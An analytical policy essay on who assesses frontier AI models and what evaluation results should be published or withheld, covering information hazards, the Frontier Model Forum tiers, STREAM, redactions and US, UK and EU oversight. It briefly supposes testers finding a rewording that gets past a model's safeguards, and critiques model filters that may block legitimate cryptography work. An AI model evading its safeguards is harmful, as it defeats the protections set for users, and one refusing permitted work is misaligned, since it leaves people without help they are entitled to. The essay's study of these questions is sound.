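Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centers to keep the people who check models against the standard separate from its author. Universities, nonprofits or companies run these centers under long-term relationships with government agencies. Liu's candidates include the Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and a national security center run by the nonprofit MITRE.

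The Defense Department would name qualified centers to assess the evidence about a model, and federal agencies with security clearances would make the final decision. The government already does something similar for cloud computing, where outside assessors check a service before an agency authorizes it. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A hospital or electricity company could then see whether it qualified for early access, and a rejected applicant could argue that officials had misapplied the criteria.

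The centers' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. This gives them an advantage over the auditors that companies have promised to hire by the end of December. But the centers depend on the government, and often on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A center might readily report an error in the test software but hesitate to tell its main sponsor that the threshold was in the wrong place.

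Liu acknowledges that the assessors would add time and expense. He calls the cost manageable because the centers already have defense contracts, secure buildings and technical staff, but he does not show how long an assessment would take. If the centers needed ten of the 30 days, the agencies would have 20 left for their own work, unless the developer agreed to wait longer. A longer review would give officials better evidence but delay access for defenders who could use the model to repair their systems. Someone could also steal an unreleased model from any additional organization that handled it.

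A new center could be more independent of the defense agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a Commerce Department laboratory that would develop ways to evaluate models and could compete with industry for staff. But it would take longer to set up than a contract with an existing center, and Commerce has its own interest in promoting American companies. For the next few models, an existing center is more realistic, and its second opinion would be useful even if imperfect.

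Under either proposal, the public would still not know where the threshold lies. Assessors could confirm that the NSA had applied its rule correctly, but people would have to trust that the rule itself was good.

### Testing in Britain and enforcement in the European Union

The UK's AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office have very different powers, and neither works like the American system.

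| | United States, under the order | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Classified level of cyber capability | None that creates legal duties | Published level of computing power, or designation by the European Commission |
| Must developers take part? | No, on paper | No | Yes, if they offer a covered model in the EU |
| Approval needed before release? | No, on paper | No | No |
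| Power to stop a release | None in the order, but officials used export controls in June | None | The Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model |

The British institute is part of a government department but is not a regulator. It tests models by agreement with their developers and gives them its findings, and the developers decide how to respond. It also publishes some of its work, including the Mythos results, whereas the US testing centre has halted its public reports.

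The institute's lack of a veto probably helps it get access, since a company risks less by sharing an unreleased model with a tester that cannot block its release. The institute can also report a dangerous capability without deciding whether the model should go on sale. But a developer can refuse access, allow too little time for proper testing or ignore the results. The institute's influence comes mainly from its expertise and the embarrassment a published finding could cause.

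The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the Act's threshold for computing power. The Commission can also use published criteria to designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to dangers.

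The Act allows the Commission to enforce these duties from August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, request access to a model's source code, and test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company that fails to comply, and the company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

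European companies and citizens can therefore read the rule the AI Office enforces, unlike the one the NSA applies. But the published rule relies on computing power, which is a poor guide to danger. The Act also does not require approval before release, so the Commission might not begin investigating until people are already using a model. Companies mostly choose their own capability tiers under the code of practice, so the AI Office has more power to enforce a threshold than to influence where a company first sets it.

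A government could combine the best parts of these arrangements. A technical institute could test models and publish what is safe to publish, while a separate regulator with legal powers decided how to act on the results. If both had access to classified intelligence, they would keep most of the NSA's advantage.

### Giving the public a say over acceptable risk

None of these arrangements includes a published limit on the acceptable probability of an AI-assisted catastrophe. Officials could ask the public to help set one without revealing any tests, because the public would decide only how much risk to accept.

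British nuclear regulation offers a precedent. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, the inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended in 1987 that the safety regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The regulator published them in 1988 and revised them in 1992 after public discussion. The guidelines included the limits British regulators still use. People could say whether they thought a 1 in 10,000 chance of death was too high even if they could not have checked an engineer's calculations.

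For AI, a government could publish a proposed limit, such as the largest acceptable increase in the yearly chance of a cyber attack that cuts off power to a million people. US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones before the rule takes effect. This process would answer part of Heath's objection. Anyone could comment, but companies and organized groups have more time and money for it than ordinary citizens, so the comments would be a poor guide to what most people want.

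A citizens' assembly would be more representative. Organizers choose members at random, balance the group by age, sex and region, and give it time to question experts before it makes recommendations. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens to consider its constitutional ban on abortion. In 2017 the assembly recommended changing the constitution, and voters approved a change in a referendum the next year. An assembly on AI could consider concrete trade-offs, such as whether to accept a somewhat higher risk of an epidemic in return for getting new medicines two years earlier.

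Most people find very small probabilities hard to judge, and an assembly's organizers could influence its answer through their choice of experts and examples. An assembly also lacks Congress's authority to bind companies, so Congress could ask an assembly for advice, vote on a limit and require agencies to explain how their thresholds stay within it. Legislators would need to revisit the limit only when people's priorities changed, while the NSA could update its tests with every generation of models.

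Officials could not yet derive a capability threshold from a public limit, because nobody can estimate the risks well enough. At first, they would have to use the limit as a guide and publish, as far as security allowed, why they thought a threshold was consistent with it. Critics could then challenge their reasoning even without seeing the benchmark.

Any national process would also leave out many of the people at risk. An epidemic or a computer worm can cross borders, so a limit chosen by Americans for American models would affect the safety of people in other countries who had no part in the decision.

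## Information hazards in evaluation results

The US government keeps its tests of cyber capability secret partly because attackers could learn from them. Companies and independent testers face a similar problem whenever they write up an evaluation of dangerous capabilities. Outsiders need details to check a result, but some of those details could help someone misuse a model.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He did not conclude that people should keep all such information secret. In many cases, he thought, the best response is to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, because knowledge does so much more good than harm. Four of his types matter most for evaluations:

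- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. A capable team may be able to work out the rest, and may try harder once it knows that something is possible.
- An attention hazard arises when publicity directs malicious people to an idea they would have overlooked, even if the idea is already public.
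- A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy. Bostrom's example is a bad role model, but a published test procedure can have the same effect.

Repeating public information can be dangerous if it helps an attacker pick out a method that works from the many available. Suppose a group knows of 50 published methods and can try only two. If it chooses at random, it has a 4 percent chance of trying the best one. A report that listed the five most dangerous methods as a warning would raise that chance to 40 percent, even though all five were already public.

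Warnings about biological weapons may have drawn al-Qaeda's attention to them. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) cites a 1999 email by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group. He wrote that it had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how simple they were to produce.

### What each part of an evaluation reveals

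| Part of the evaluation | What an attacker could learn | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Which problems specialists regard as the real obstacles | Attention, plus data if the answers are included |
| Methods for drawing out a model's full ability | How to get more out of a model, perhaps one the attacker already has | Template |
| Transcripts | The model's advice, and which parts of it experts judged correct | Data |
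| Score | Which model to use, and for what | Attention |
| The fact that a model crossed a threshold | That something people had doubted is possible | Idea and attention |

Transcripts are usually the most hazardous part of evaluation results. A novice who gets ten different answers from a chatbot may not know which one would work, but a transcript marked by an expert would show which one would. Developers also often test models with the safeguards off, so publishing those transcripts would give everyone the answers that their filters block.

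Deciding whether to publish the methods is harder. A set of prompts and tools that brings out one model's best performance will often work on another, so it can stay useful to attackers long after the tested model is obsolete. But reviewers need to know the methods, because a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

A breakdown by task reveals much more than a single overall score, since an attacker could see which jobs to give the model and which still need a human specialist. In 2024, Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote that it seemed safe to discuss models' ability to provide information about well-known biological weapons and the public methods for measuring that ability. They were more worried about discussing models' ability to come up with novel weapons. Even the best models were much weaker then, so knowing which one scored highest was less useful to an attacker.

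A developer can seldom hide for long that a model has crossed a threshold, because it has to explain why it is restricting the model. When OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating for cyber security, criminals learned that such a model existed, but not how to build or use one. Defenders learned that they should repair their systems sooner.

### The dispute over two bird-flu papers

Biologists argued publicly over similar questions in 2011 and 2012. The H5N1 bird-flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but did not spread easily from person to person. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for flu in humans. A team led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar result.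 Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's team submitted its paper to *Nature*.

US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board could only make recommendations. In December, all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals remove key details and that only researchers who needed those details receive them. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the members thought the security risk outweighed the benefits for vaccines and for monitoring wild birds. The journals agreed, although *Science* wanted the government to provide a written plan for sharing the details with responsible scientists. In January, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted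 a year.

In February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization and called for full publication. In March, the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, attributes the reversal to the revised papers, which contained more information about how the viruses spread, and to the board's decision that the research was less dangerous than it had first appeared. But board member Ken Berns said officials also "couldn't make redaction work". There was no good international system for sending the details to the people who needed them, and no agency wanted to run one. Government policy did not help. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that a 1985 directive recognized only open publication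 and classification. Officials could hardly classify work that scientists had already done in unclassified laboratories.

The board also acted too late to prevent much of the hazard. Fouchier had already announced his result and described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The dangerous idea was already in the newspapers, so the board could protect only the details. The argument about whether to publish them then drew more attention to the work.

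Expert boards can still be useful. Members should change their minds when they get better evidence, and the 12–6 vote suggests that the remaining question was difficult. The failure was that nobody had prepared a way to carry out the board's first recommendation. In 2007 the board had proposed a system for overseeing such research, but it was still waiting for an official response when the dispute began, according to *Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. In March 2012, the month the board reversed itself, the government adopted a policy for reviewing projects before funding them.

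AI evaluators have less excuse than virologists for waiting until the end to decide who will see their results. A virologist's experiment can produce a dangerous result unexpectedly, but someone who tests whether a model can help make a weapon knows in advance that the answer may be dangerous. The tester and the developer can therefore agree before the test on who will see each part of the results. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends this kind of early decision for biological research.

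### METR's tests and Auto-GPT

METR has described a case in which one of its evaluations may have served as a template. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, was testing how well language models could carry out tasks on their own, and OpenAI described some of this work in the GPT-4 system card. Toran Bruce Richards, the creator of Auto-GPT, told the group that this description had inspired him. Auto-GPT is a program that lets a language model set itself tasks and work through them.

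Richards needed only the idea for the test, not a transcript or a dangerous answer. The effect on the pace of AI development was probably small. ARC Evals thought someone would soon have built a similar program anyway, since developers had independently created LangChain, another tool for building AI agents, before ARC Evals published its work.

When the group published a fuller report on its tests, it still left out complete transcripts and detailed accounts of what its agents did well and badly, but said other safety researchers could request more. Its best guess was that publishing more would have reduced risk overall, and that most people with a stake in the matter would have approved. But some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns, so the group decided to "err on the side of caution for the time being".

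Acting against one's own best guess in this way can make sense, because an evaluator can publish a transcript later but cannot take one back. Letting each group decide alone is also dangerous. Suppose ten groups know the same hazardous fact, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them will publish it is 65 percent. Listening to worried colleagues reduces this danger, but giving every reviewer a veto would let the most anxious one decide what the public could learn about AI models.

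### The argument for withholding

The case for withholding part of an evaluation has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The information would help attackers do serious harm.
2. The attackers do not have it and would not soon find it themselves.
3. The secret will hold for long enough to matter.
4. Defenders will lose less from the secrecy than attackers will.
5. The evaluator should therefore withhold the information.

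How much the information helps an attacker depends on what else they need. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. One piece is worth little if many others are missing, and the piece that is hardest to find is the most hazardous. In biology, that piece may be practical skill. A transcript in which a model correctly works out why an experiment failed is therefore more dangerous than one in which it repeats a textbook.

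Whether attackers already have the information depends on who they are. A state weapons program can probably rediscover anything that is easy to find, so publishing it gives the program little and may help defenders, but amateurs may never find it on their own. Lewis and colleagues conclude that publishing even easily rediscovered information can be risky when there are many unsophisticated attackers.

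Withholding information that others will eventually discover can still be worthwhile. Bakerlee and Alexanian imagine a design for a new biological weapon that accounts for 5 percent of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If everyone will learn of it in ten years, the world will be exposed to it for 20 of those 30 years. Publishing it today would increase the exposure by 50 percent, to the full 30 years. They conclude that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, but that overstates the effect. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10 percent, the design would account for 0.5 percentage points of it, and publishing early would add another 0.25. This is still a lot for one disclosure, although the calculation leaves out what defenders might do with ten years' warning.

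A secret is harder to keep once people know it exists. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. An attacker can likewise learn where to look from a visible gap in an evaluation report. An evaluator could avoid this by leaving out the material without saying so, but readers would then think they had seen all the evidence.

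The claim that secrecy hurts defenders less than attackers is the easiest to get wrong. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence because there was no known treatment, but this also limited how many groups could work on one. When other laboratories received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues think wider disclosure might have done more good than harm, since secrecy had made it harder to discover that the danger was overstated.

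Knowing the details of a weakness usually helps defenders more in cyber security than in biology, because programmers can often fix a software flaw within days of learning about it, while nobody can quickly fix a weakness in the human immune system. Bakerlee and Alexanian add that many of the best protections against disease, such as cleaner indoor air, work against a wide range of threats, so defenders can pursue them without knowing the details of any one.

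The decision to publish a result should weigh the damage it could enable, the chance of keeping it secret, and the harm secrecy would do to defenders. Suppose publishing would let attackers do $100 million of damage, and there is a 60 percent chance of keeping the result secret until defenders are ready. Withholding it would prevent $60 million of damage on average. If the secrecy slowed defenders enough to cost $80 million, it would be better to publish, even though the information is dangerous and the secret would probably hold.

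Whoever does this calculation may also have something to hide. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that access to secrets is the main source of power for many insiders, and agrees that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical. A company that withholds its transcripts may be protecting the public or hiding poor testing, and only someone independent who has seen the transcripts can tell which.

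### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

AI companies confronted this argument on a large scale in 2026, when their models became good at finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transactions and private messages secure. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The decision to publish was easy at first, because neither attack threatened any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could not be a better time for AI to get good at such work, since the world was already moving to new standards.

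On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the findings did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

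Parts of the secret were already public. A week earlier, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, had noted speculation that AI labs were holding back dangerous results. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

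VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. He writes that the administration asked for a pause, and it is unclear whether every company agreed. Among other things, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. The NSA has since disputed the reports and denied that it is slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

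On December 4, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, replied to the idea of slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, but opposes slowing discovery itself. She argues that people trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

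Her distinction is useful because the case for keeping a method secret is much stronger than the case for stopping the research. The methods would clearly help an attacker. But if an attack needs enormous computing power, the most likely attackers are states, which are also the most likely to find the weaknesses themselves. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third group with similar models could probably do the same. Secrecy will therefore delay attacks at best. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, and even a few months' delay could matter to them. Secrecy will do less to protect messages that spies have already recorded and can decrypt later.

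Defenders lose unusually little by not knowing what is wrong with the old encryption standards, because they can switch to the new ones anyway, though they do lose some guidance about which systems to replace first. The official warnings of December 2 did not help them decide. The NSA described "a significant threat", but in a joint statement, it and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

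Outside experts also cannot check the companies' claim that the new standards are safe from these weaknesses. Green's post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. Experts can verify a subtler improvement only by studying its mathematics, which the companies are keeping secret.

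On balance, Anthropic and OpenAI were right to withhold the methods and to announce that the weaknesses exist. Without the announcement, many organizations would have had little reason to make an expensive change to their systems sooner than planned.

A pause in research is harder to justify, but Goldwasser's reply does not fully answer the fear of theft. An American pause would not stop Chinese researchers from making their own discoveries, but it would leave them with less to steal. Bostrom similarly argued that a country far ahead of its rivals in weapons research may be safer if it slows down, since its discoveries tend to leak. In cryptography, though, the country would also lose its early warning of weaknesses. Officials could urge everyone to change systems in December only because researchers had found the weaknesses first. Better security around the findings would reduce the risk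 of theft while keeping that warning.

Restrictions on the models could do more damage. By December 8 Anthropic had banned all customers, including security professionals it had verified, from using Claude to develop new ways to break widely used cryptography. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged its filters might also block some work on designing new cryptography. Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, argues that such limits will hinder the engineers who have to find and replace vulnerable systems. He also expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that small companies and independent researchers will not get.

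Anthropic expects the change to affect fewer than 0.006 percent of sessions with its Opus models. Because few people work on cryptography, that small share could still include many of their sessions. If cryptographers accounted for one session in 10,000, the filters could interrupt up to 60 percent of their sessions and still stay within Anthropic's estimate. Some of the interrupted sessions would belong to people checking whether the new standards are safe.

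## Rules on what evaluators publish and withhold

Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to withhold about each cryptography finding as it came in. But developers test their major models for biological capabilities repeatedly, so they can decide in advance who will see which results. An industry association has proposed rules mainly to prevent harm from publication, and a group of researchers has proposed others mainly to make published results easier to check.

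### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the details of a biological evaluation into three tiers. The guidance reflects early thinking among the Forum's member companies. It is deliberately cautious, advising evaluators to share a detail more widely only if they are highly confident that it will not help attackers or attract their attention.

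| Who sees it | What they see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, the field of biology, the type of test, the participants' expertise, the models tested, example tasks, the method of analysis, the main findings, full results on public benchmarks, and the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | A full account of how an attacker might use the model, detailed methods, a detailed interpretation of the results, and an outline of how testers improved the model's performance |
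| The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific ways to exploit a model, training data, and private sets of questions |

As members of a trusted network, government agencies can see everything in the second tier, but they get the most sensitive details only if they need them for a decision.

Eight of the 18 items can move between tiers depending on the results. For example, a report should normally name the model, but not if the model is unreleased and the findings could help someone use it to do serious harm. Evaluators may share a specific vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

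Some experts told the Forum that a company should publish more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because the company has less to hide and outsiders need to check the claim. If the model has crossed a threshold, the company might publish little more than the overall level of risk. This makes sense because wrongly calling a model safe is usually more dangerous than wrongly calling it dangerous. But the advice doesn't cover precautionary classifications, in which the company claims neither that the model has the capability nor that it lacks it. Scientists whose work the new safeguards interrupt would have good reason to ask for the evidence.

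The experts also disagreed about whether companies should publish the methods testers use to get a model's best performance. Many wanted them published, but not enough agreed to put them in the public tier. The Forum suggests that a company could instead publish the number of hours its testers spent, or general facts such as whether the model could use other software.

### What STREAM requires

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a checklist for the reports that developers publish with their models. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers only question benchmarks in chemistry and biology. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

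- Threat: what danger the test relates to, what score would confirm or rule out a worrying capability, and a sample question with an answer.
- Construction: how many questions there are, what form they take, who wrote and checked the marking scheme, and how reliable the marking is.
- Elicitation: the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and how testers tried to get its best performance.
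- Performance: typical or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline: how well human experts did and who they were, or why there is no human comparison.
- Interpretation: what the developer concludes, what evidence would prove it wrong, how it expects models to do in the near future, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them.

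STREAM measures how clearly a company describes its tests, not how good the tests are. A company could earn full marks for honestly describing a poor test, but readers could then see that the test was poor. The criteria about time and disagreement also help readers judge the results. For example, readers who know that staff had two days to study the results can judge much better how far to trust them, and this information would not help an attacker.

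McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave hazardous details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. Under STREAM, a company can earn credit this way for a detail the public never sees. The Forum's tiers govern who may see a detail, whereas STREAM also gives companies a reason to let someone independent see it and report back.

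### Scores for three reports from spring 2025

Three of STREAM's creators applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, all three discussed their differences, and the companies had a chance to object.

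All three reports left out a great deal. For its best-described test, the Gemini report met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria, even counting those it met in part. The Opus 4 report met 11 of 23. OpenAI's report was inconsistent across tests, meeting 11 of 20 criteria for one and 8 of 22 for another.

A company that combined the best practices from the three reports would have met 16 of the 23 criteria for individual tests at least partly, and eight of those fully. No report met the other seven, even partly. None of the reports printed a sample question, fully described the elicitation methods or named concrete results that would overturn the company's conclusions.

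Some of these omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later used the harder format it recommends, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35. A reader of OpenAI's report would have missed this improvement in virology. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format when OpenAI reported its scores, though.

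Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest. Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but did not make clear whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. Reed and colleagues argue that one sample question, with any dangerous content removed, would have made this clearer without spoiling the rest of the test.

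The scores are for reports that predate STREAM, so they are a poor guide to what companies publish now. For instance, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra at least names the kind of evidence that might change the company's mind.

### One test under both schemes

Suppose a company gives a new model 120 private questions about why attempts to grow a virus failed. With its safeguards off and carefully written prompts, the model averages 62 percent over five runs, compared with an average of 30 percent for 24 virologists. The testers also find a way to reword requests that gets past the finished product's safeguards.

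| Line in the company's internal report | Forum's tiers | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested troubleshooting in virology." | Public | Public |
| "The test had 120 short-answer questions, which another model marked." | Public in outline | Public, with details of how the company checked the marking |
| "The model averaged 62 percent." | Public | Public, with the margin of error and number of runs |
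| "24 virologists averaged 30 percent." | Public | Public, with how the company recruited them |
| A sample question | Public, with the virus's name removed | Public, with a sample answer and any dangerous content removed |
| "A score below 25 percent would have ruled out concern." | Not listed | Public |
| How a novice could use the answers to make a weapon | Trusted networks | Explained publicly, with hazardous details going to a third party |
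| The prompts that raised the score | Trusted networks or private | Described publicly, or shown to a third party that vouches for them |
| The other 119 questions | Private | Not required |
| The rewording that defeats the safeguards | Private until fixed | Not required |

Under the Forum's tiers, the public would learn that the model scored about twice as high as the experts, but might not learn what score would have reassured the company or how hard the testers had tried. Under STREAM, the public would learn both, although the only evidence of the testers' effort might be a third party's statement.

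The company could follow both schemes at once. It could give the prompts to the UK's AI Security Institute as a member of its trusted network, and the institute could state publicly that the testers had made a thorough attempt. The main obstacle is that the Forum's guidance lets the company skip this step. Since 62 percent is a worrying score, the company could reasonably take the guidance to mean it may publish only that the model is high-risk.

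### Redaction in a company policy and two sets of rules

Anthropic's policy, California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice all let a company remove material from what it publishes. They differ most in who gets to read the full text.

| | Anthropic's policy | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted reasons | Legal duties, intellectual property, public safety, personal privacy, and possibly others | Trade secrets, cyber security, public safety, national security, and compliance with other laws | Keeping safeguards effective and protecting sensitive commercial information |
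| Does the company have to disclose that it removed something? | Yes, and it aims to give a brief reason | Yes, with the nature of the material and the reason, as far as it safely can | No, since it publishes only a summary |
| Who sees the full text? | The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, at least 200 employees and any outside reviewers | Nobody automatically, but the company must keep it for five years | The EU's AI Office, unless national security law prevents it |

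Anthropic may withhold material from an outside reviewer to obey the law or protect its legal rights, but not merely because the material is sensitive or might leak. The reviewer judges whether the stated reasons for the redactions are convincing and whether any of the missing material is relevant to a disagreement with the company. However, Anthropic has to commission such a review only in the narrow case described earlier.

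The European arrangement gives the full text to an authority that can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but members of the public who read a summary can't tell what the company left out. Under the Californian law, the public can see that something is missing, but no official routinely reads the missing material. The five-year rule at least preserves it in case the state needs it for a lawsuit.

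All these rules cover only material included in a report, so a report with no redactions can be as hard to check as a heavily redacted one if it relies on unpublished evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reviews Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied heavily on such evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the company's models. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in the report, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out the unpublished evidence.

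### The halt to American test reports

US officials have told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing centre, to pause its public reports while the government carries out President Trump's order on covered frontier models. The Wall Street Journal reported the pause on June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

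Five months later, the centre was still not publishing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, also cites two former government officials who said that officials at the centre had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring more attention and money to the centre, whose budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

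Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had objected in a June letter to two White House officials. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role in testing but asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

The DeepSeek reports are a good argument against a complete halt to publication. Anyone can download and test those models, so withholding the results hides little from attackers and deprives companies considering the models of a warning. The case for secrecy is much stronger for an unreleased American model, because detailed results could show foreign spies which models are worth stealing. The Forum's tiers would let the centre publish, for instance, a full report on the Chinese model and a general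 finding about the American one.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

In October 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic has a capability threshold for this speedup because faster research could bring every other dangerous capability sooner. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the increase.

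METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. METR was also free to share its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers", so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, and other experts might have read it differently.

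In November, Liam Byrne, chair of a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 and refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She called the material "highly commercially sensitive" and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

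METR also read the private version of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a consultant's commentary (Brinsa, 2026), says the public and private versions gave different impressions of how close Anthropic was to a twofold speed-up in its research. The public version stated that AI was making the research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

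If Brinsa's account is right, the public statement was defensible but misleading, because "less than two" could mean 1.2 or 1.97, and the difference matters a great deal to someone watching for the figure to reach a threshold of two. The more precise figure seems unlikely to have helped a terrorist or a rival.

### Safety, security and commercial reasons

It matters whether a company withholds evidence for safety, security or commercial reasons, because each justifies keeping the evidence from different people. Safety reasons concern people who would misuse a model. Security reasons concern people who would break into computer systems, steal a model or learn what an intelligence agency knows. Commercial reasons concern rivals.

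A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards could be useful to anyone with an internet connection, so the company should show it to very few people until it no longer works, and can then release it. The NSA's tests might reveal unrepaired flaws in power stations, so only officials with security clearances should see them. A training method is useful mainly to someone who trains large models, so a company could safely show it to a judge or a legislator who could keep it confidential.

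Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence is partly commercial and partly about safety. Faster rivals would hurt its business, and they would also make the world more dangerous if AI is already advancing too quickly for safeguards to keep up. The safety argument is consistent with chief executive Dario Amodei's public call in September for companies to slow the pace. But almost any fact about how to build a better model could speed up a competitor, so a company could use this reason to withhold nearly all its evidence about its own progress.

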